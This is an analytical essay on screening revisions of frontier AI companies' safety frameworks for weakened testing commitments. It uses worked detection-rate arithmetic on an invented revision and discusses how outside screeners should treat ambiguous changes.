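A revision can narrow a definition while appearing only to tidy it. Google's threshold for accelerating AI research once covered a model that "can or has been used" to speed progress substantially, and gave a doubling of the pace as the example. In September 2025 the company deleted the example and the words "can or", and described its thresholds as "sharpened". A model that could speed up research but had not yet done so no longer met the definition. A screener should record this as a moved threshold. The change also delays detection, because staff can't establish that a model has crossed the threshold until it is already in use inside the company.

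Even an entry that a company describes as a clarification can include the removal of a testing commitment. In March 2025, Anthropic introduced version 2.1 as an update that "clarifies" which thresholds call for stronger safeguards. According to the same entry, Anthropic also dropped its commitment to have the tests for each safety level defined by the time it developed models at the level below. It explained that thresholds don't naturally come in groups, and promised to reconsider the whole list whenever it upgraded its safeguards. The explanation is reasonable, but under the new text Anthropic could approach a threshold without having written the tests for it.

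Changes that only look like cuts tend to remove a familiar number. Naver, a South Korean technology company, used to aim for quarterly evaluations, or sooner if performance had increased sixfold. It replaced these with an assessment before each launch and evaluations afterwards, which Zhu counts as a weakening. Whether Naver now tests less depends on how often it launches models. With six launches a year, it would assess more often than before, each time before the public had access, but with two it would assess less often unless the later evaluations made up the difference. It also matters whether the launch assessment measures dangerous capabilities or only reviews the intended use.

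### An invented revision

Suppose a developer starts from the earlier baseline, where detection is 0.95 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.95 ≈ 65%, and publishes a revision with four changes:

- It runs full assessments after every 8× increase in effective compute instead of every 4×.
- It adds an automated check after each training run.
- It replaces a rule that evaluators must spend at least 1% of training compute on elicitation with a promise of "appropriate" effort.
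- It renames the testing team.

In its changelog, the company describes the package as "a more continuous and flexible approach to evaluation".

The new name affects none of the detection steps, so the screener only has to confirm that the same people still do the work. The longer interval affects timing. At ninefold annual growth, the gap between full assessments goes from 7.6 months to 11.4. If the company uses a 6× buffer, a model just below the alert could now be a third past the capability threshold by its next full assessment. Suppose the share of assessments that finish before exposure falls from 0.9 to 0.75. With nothing else changed, detection would be

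0.95 × 0.75 × 0.8 × 0.95 ≈ 54%.

The automated check is there to make up for this. A quarter of full assessments would now come too late, and if the check catches 60% of those cases and leads to a full assessment in time, the share that finish in time is

0.75 + 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.9.

Detection is then back at 65%, but only if the wording commits the company to acting on the check's result as well as running the check. Otherwise the company could comply by filing the result away, and detection would stay at 54%. "Each training run" also needs a definition. METR's example framework requires its lighter tests at every doubling of effective compute and after each phase of post-training. If the invented company counts only pretraining as a training run, a model could go through months of reinforcement learning without a check.

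The company can test the 60% figure by running the check on older models that its full assessments flagged. If it has ten such models and the check catches six, the true rate could be anywhere from about 26% to 88%. Over that range, overall detection varies only from 59% to 70%, because only a quarter of the cases depend on the check.

Elicitation is the larger uncertainty. If the evaluators go on spending 1%, sensitivity stays at 0.8. Suppose that if they do the least that anyone could call appropriate, it falls to 0.5. Even if the check works as hoped, detection then lies somewhere between

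0.95 × 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.95 ≈ 41%

and 65%. Out of 20 crossings, the company would find about eight at the bottom of the range and 13 at the top. The bottom could be lower still, since weak elicitation would probably weaken the automated check too. If the check then caught only 40% of the late cases, detection would fall to 38%.

A developer can sometimes justify less frequent assessments by making each one deeper. This company can't rely on that argument, because it has deleted its only numerical minimum for depth. It might choose to use more than 1%, but the new text doesn't require it to.

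The verdict on the published text is therefore "cannot tell", because the text no longer includes the 1% requirement. A screener inside the company could probably settle the question in an afternoon. If an internal protocol still requires 1%, there is no loss of sensitivity as long as the check works. If the records show that evaluators have already cut their effort, the company can test its last few models at both levels of effort and compare the scores. The screener should decide beforehand how large a loss to accept, as in a non-inferiority trial. With a margin of five percentage points, sensitivity must not fall below about 0.74.

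The company could also remove the doubt by writing "appropriate effort, and at least 1% of training compute". If it objects that 1% is now too much or too little, it can propose another figure and explain the choice. If it refused to name any minimum, the screener would have no reason to assume the top of the range, although the refusal would not prove that the company plans to do less.

### False alarms and missed losses

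A screener can mistake a harmless change for a loss or pass a change that weakens detection. All twelve companies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* plan to update their frameworks, so false alarms would soon become frequent. Staff who have to defend every harmless change, such as a new job title, will stop listening to the screener, and they may put off replacing tests that no longer work. A missed loss causes less trouble at first, because weaker testing makes the company's record look better.

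A second reader helps with both mistakes, but more with some judgements than others. Zhu had language models repeat the classification several times and measured their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. The runs scored at least 0.9 on whether a change was material and on whether it strengthened or weakened the commitment, but 0.76 to 0.80 on whether the developer had properly announced it. After Zhu reviewed the disagreements, the share of changes that developers had not mentioned even in general terms fell from 53% to 30%, while the share of weakenings fell only from 77% to 75%. No person other than Zhu classified the changes independently, and similar models may make the same misreadings. Still, careful readers seem able to agree on whether a change in wording strengthens or weakens a commitment.

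A change's effect on detection is harder to agree on, and Zhu's method doesn't estimate it. The method counts deleting a 4× trigger as one weakening, the same as deleting a promise to hold an annual discussion. It also classifies a commitment as weakened if it becomes stronger in one way and weaker in another. This rule helps keep counts consistent, but a screener who applied it to the invented revision would judge the new schedule weaker without working out whether the automated check makes up for the longer interval.

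### Whether "cannot tell" should count as a loss

How a screener treats doubtful changes largely determines whether missed losses or false alarms are more common. In a hypothetical set of 100 changed clauses, 20 weaken detection. The screener labels 12 clauses "loss", and ten of those are real losses. Another 61 are labeled "no loss", including three real losses. The remaining 27 are labeled "cannot tell", including seven real losses.

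| Treatment of "cannot tell" | Changes flagged | False alarms | Losses missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| As no loss | 12 | 2 | 10 |
| As a loss | 39 | 22 | 3 |

Treating doubtful cases as losses catches seven more real losses and raises 20 more false alarms. This is worthwhile if missing a loss is at least three times as bad as raising a false alarm. That is easily true for a biological weapons threshold, since checking a false alarm might take a few days of side-by-side testing, but it may not be true for a minor reporting rule.

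The best argument for the strict treatment is that letting doubtful changes pass would reward vague wording. A developer can turn almost any loss into a "cannot tell" by replacing a number with an adjective, so a company that wants to test less would do better to be vague than to state a lower number honestly. Mowshowitz's complaint about version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy was that "maximum flexibility means requiring maximum trust". The developer also holds the evidence and can usually produce it with far less effort than anyone else would need to guess at it. OpenAI already reasons this way about its models when it treats a model as past a threshold because it can't rule that out.

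Zhu's figures are also a reason not to presume that an unexplained change is neutral. Among existing commitments that changed materially, three quarters became weaker, disappeared or moved elsewhere. Zhu's rule is to count mixed cases as weakened, but the share is still 70% without them. The figures cover every kind of commitment, not only testing, so they don't show how likely it is that a particular clause was weakened.

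Another argument against the strict treatment is that it creates bad incentives. Google never had a minimum for elicitation, so a strict screener would have no deletion to object to, while a company that once wrote "1%" would be marked down for removing the figure, even though it ended up in the same position. Developers would learn to write vague frameworks from the start, and they might also keep strict wording that they no longer follow. Williams and Freund think it better, on balance, for a company to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it won't honour.

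An outsider who counts every doubtful change as a loss may end up measuring a company's secrecy rather than its testing. Stelling and colleagues point out that a company might strengthen its internal process while simplifying the public text, or do the reverse. An outsider can't easily tell the two cases apart. A screener who reported a loss in both would sometimes accuse a company falsely, and a few false accusations would make the true ones easier to dismiss.

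These objections are convincing about what a screener should say in public, but less so about what a company should do. A board that gets a "cannot tell" can keep the old rule until staff supply the missing evidence, without accusing anyone. This treats the doubt as a loss for now and gives the people who want the revision a reason to answer quickly. If the old rule no longer works, perhaps because every model now passes the test, the board can adopt the new one and have staff assume that the model has the capability until they can show otherwise. The rule should be equally demanding for companies that never published a number. The screener can ask them for their current minimum and judge later revisions against it.

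An outside screener can't keep the old rule in force, so when the evidence is inconclusive it should publish a verdict of "cannot tell" and name the evidence that would settle the question. For the invented revision, it would publicly ask how much compute evaluators used for elicitation on the last three models and how much they will use on the next. Readers can then take into account whether the company answers.

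Zhu proposes a legal duty for developers to list each material change to a commitment, with its direction, in a form that readers can check against the text. A redline would satisfy the duty automatically, though Zhu concedes that a company could comply in form only, by marking every edit without flagging the important ones. The EU's AI Office already receives each updated framework from companies that have signed the Code of Practice, so it could make such lists without a new law. Screeners would then not have to search for deleted clauses and would have more time for the testing records, though a list of changes would not show how many crossings a developer will miss.
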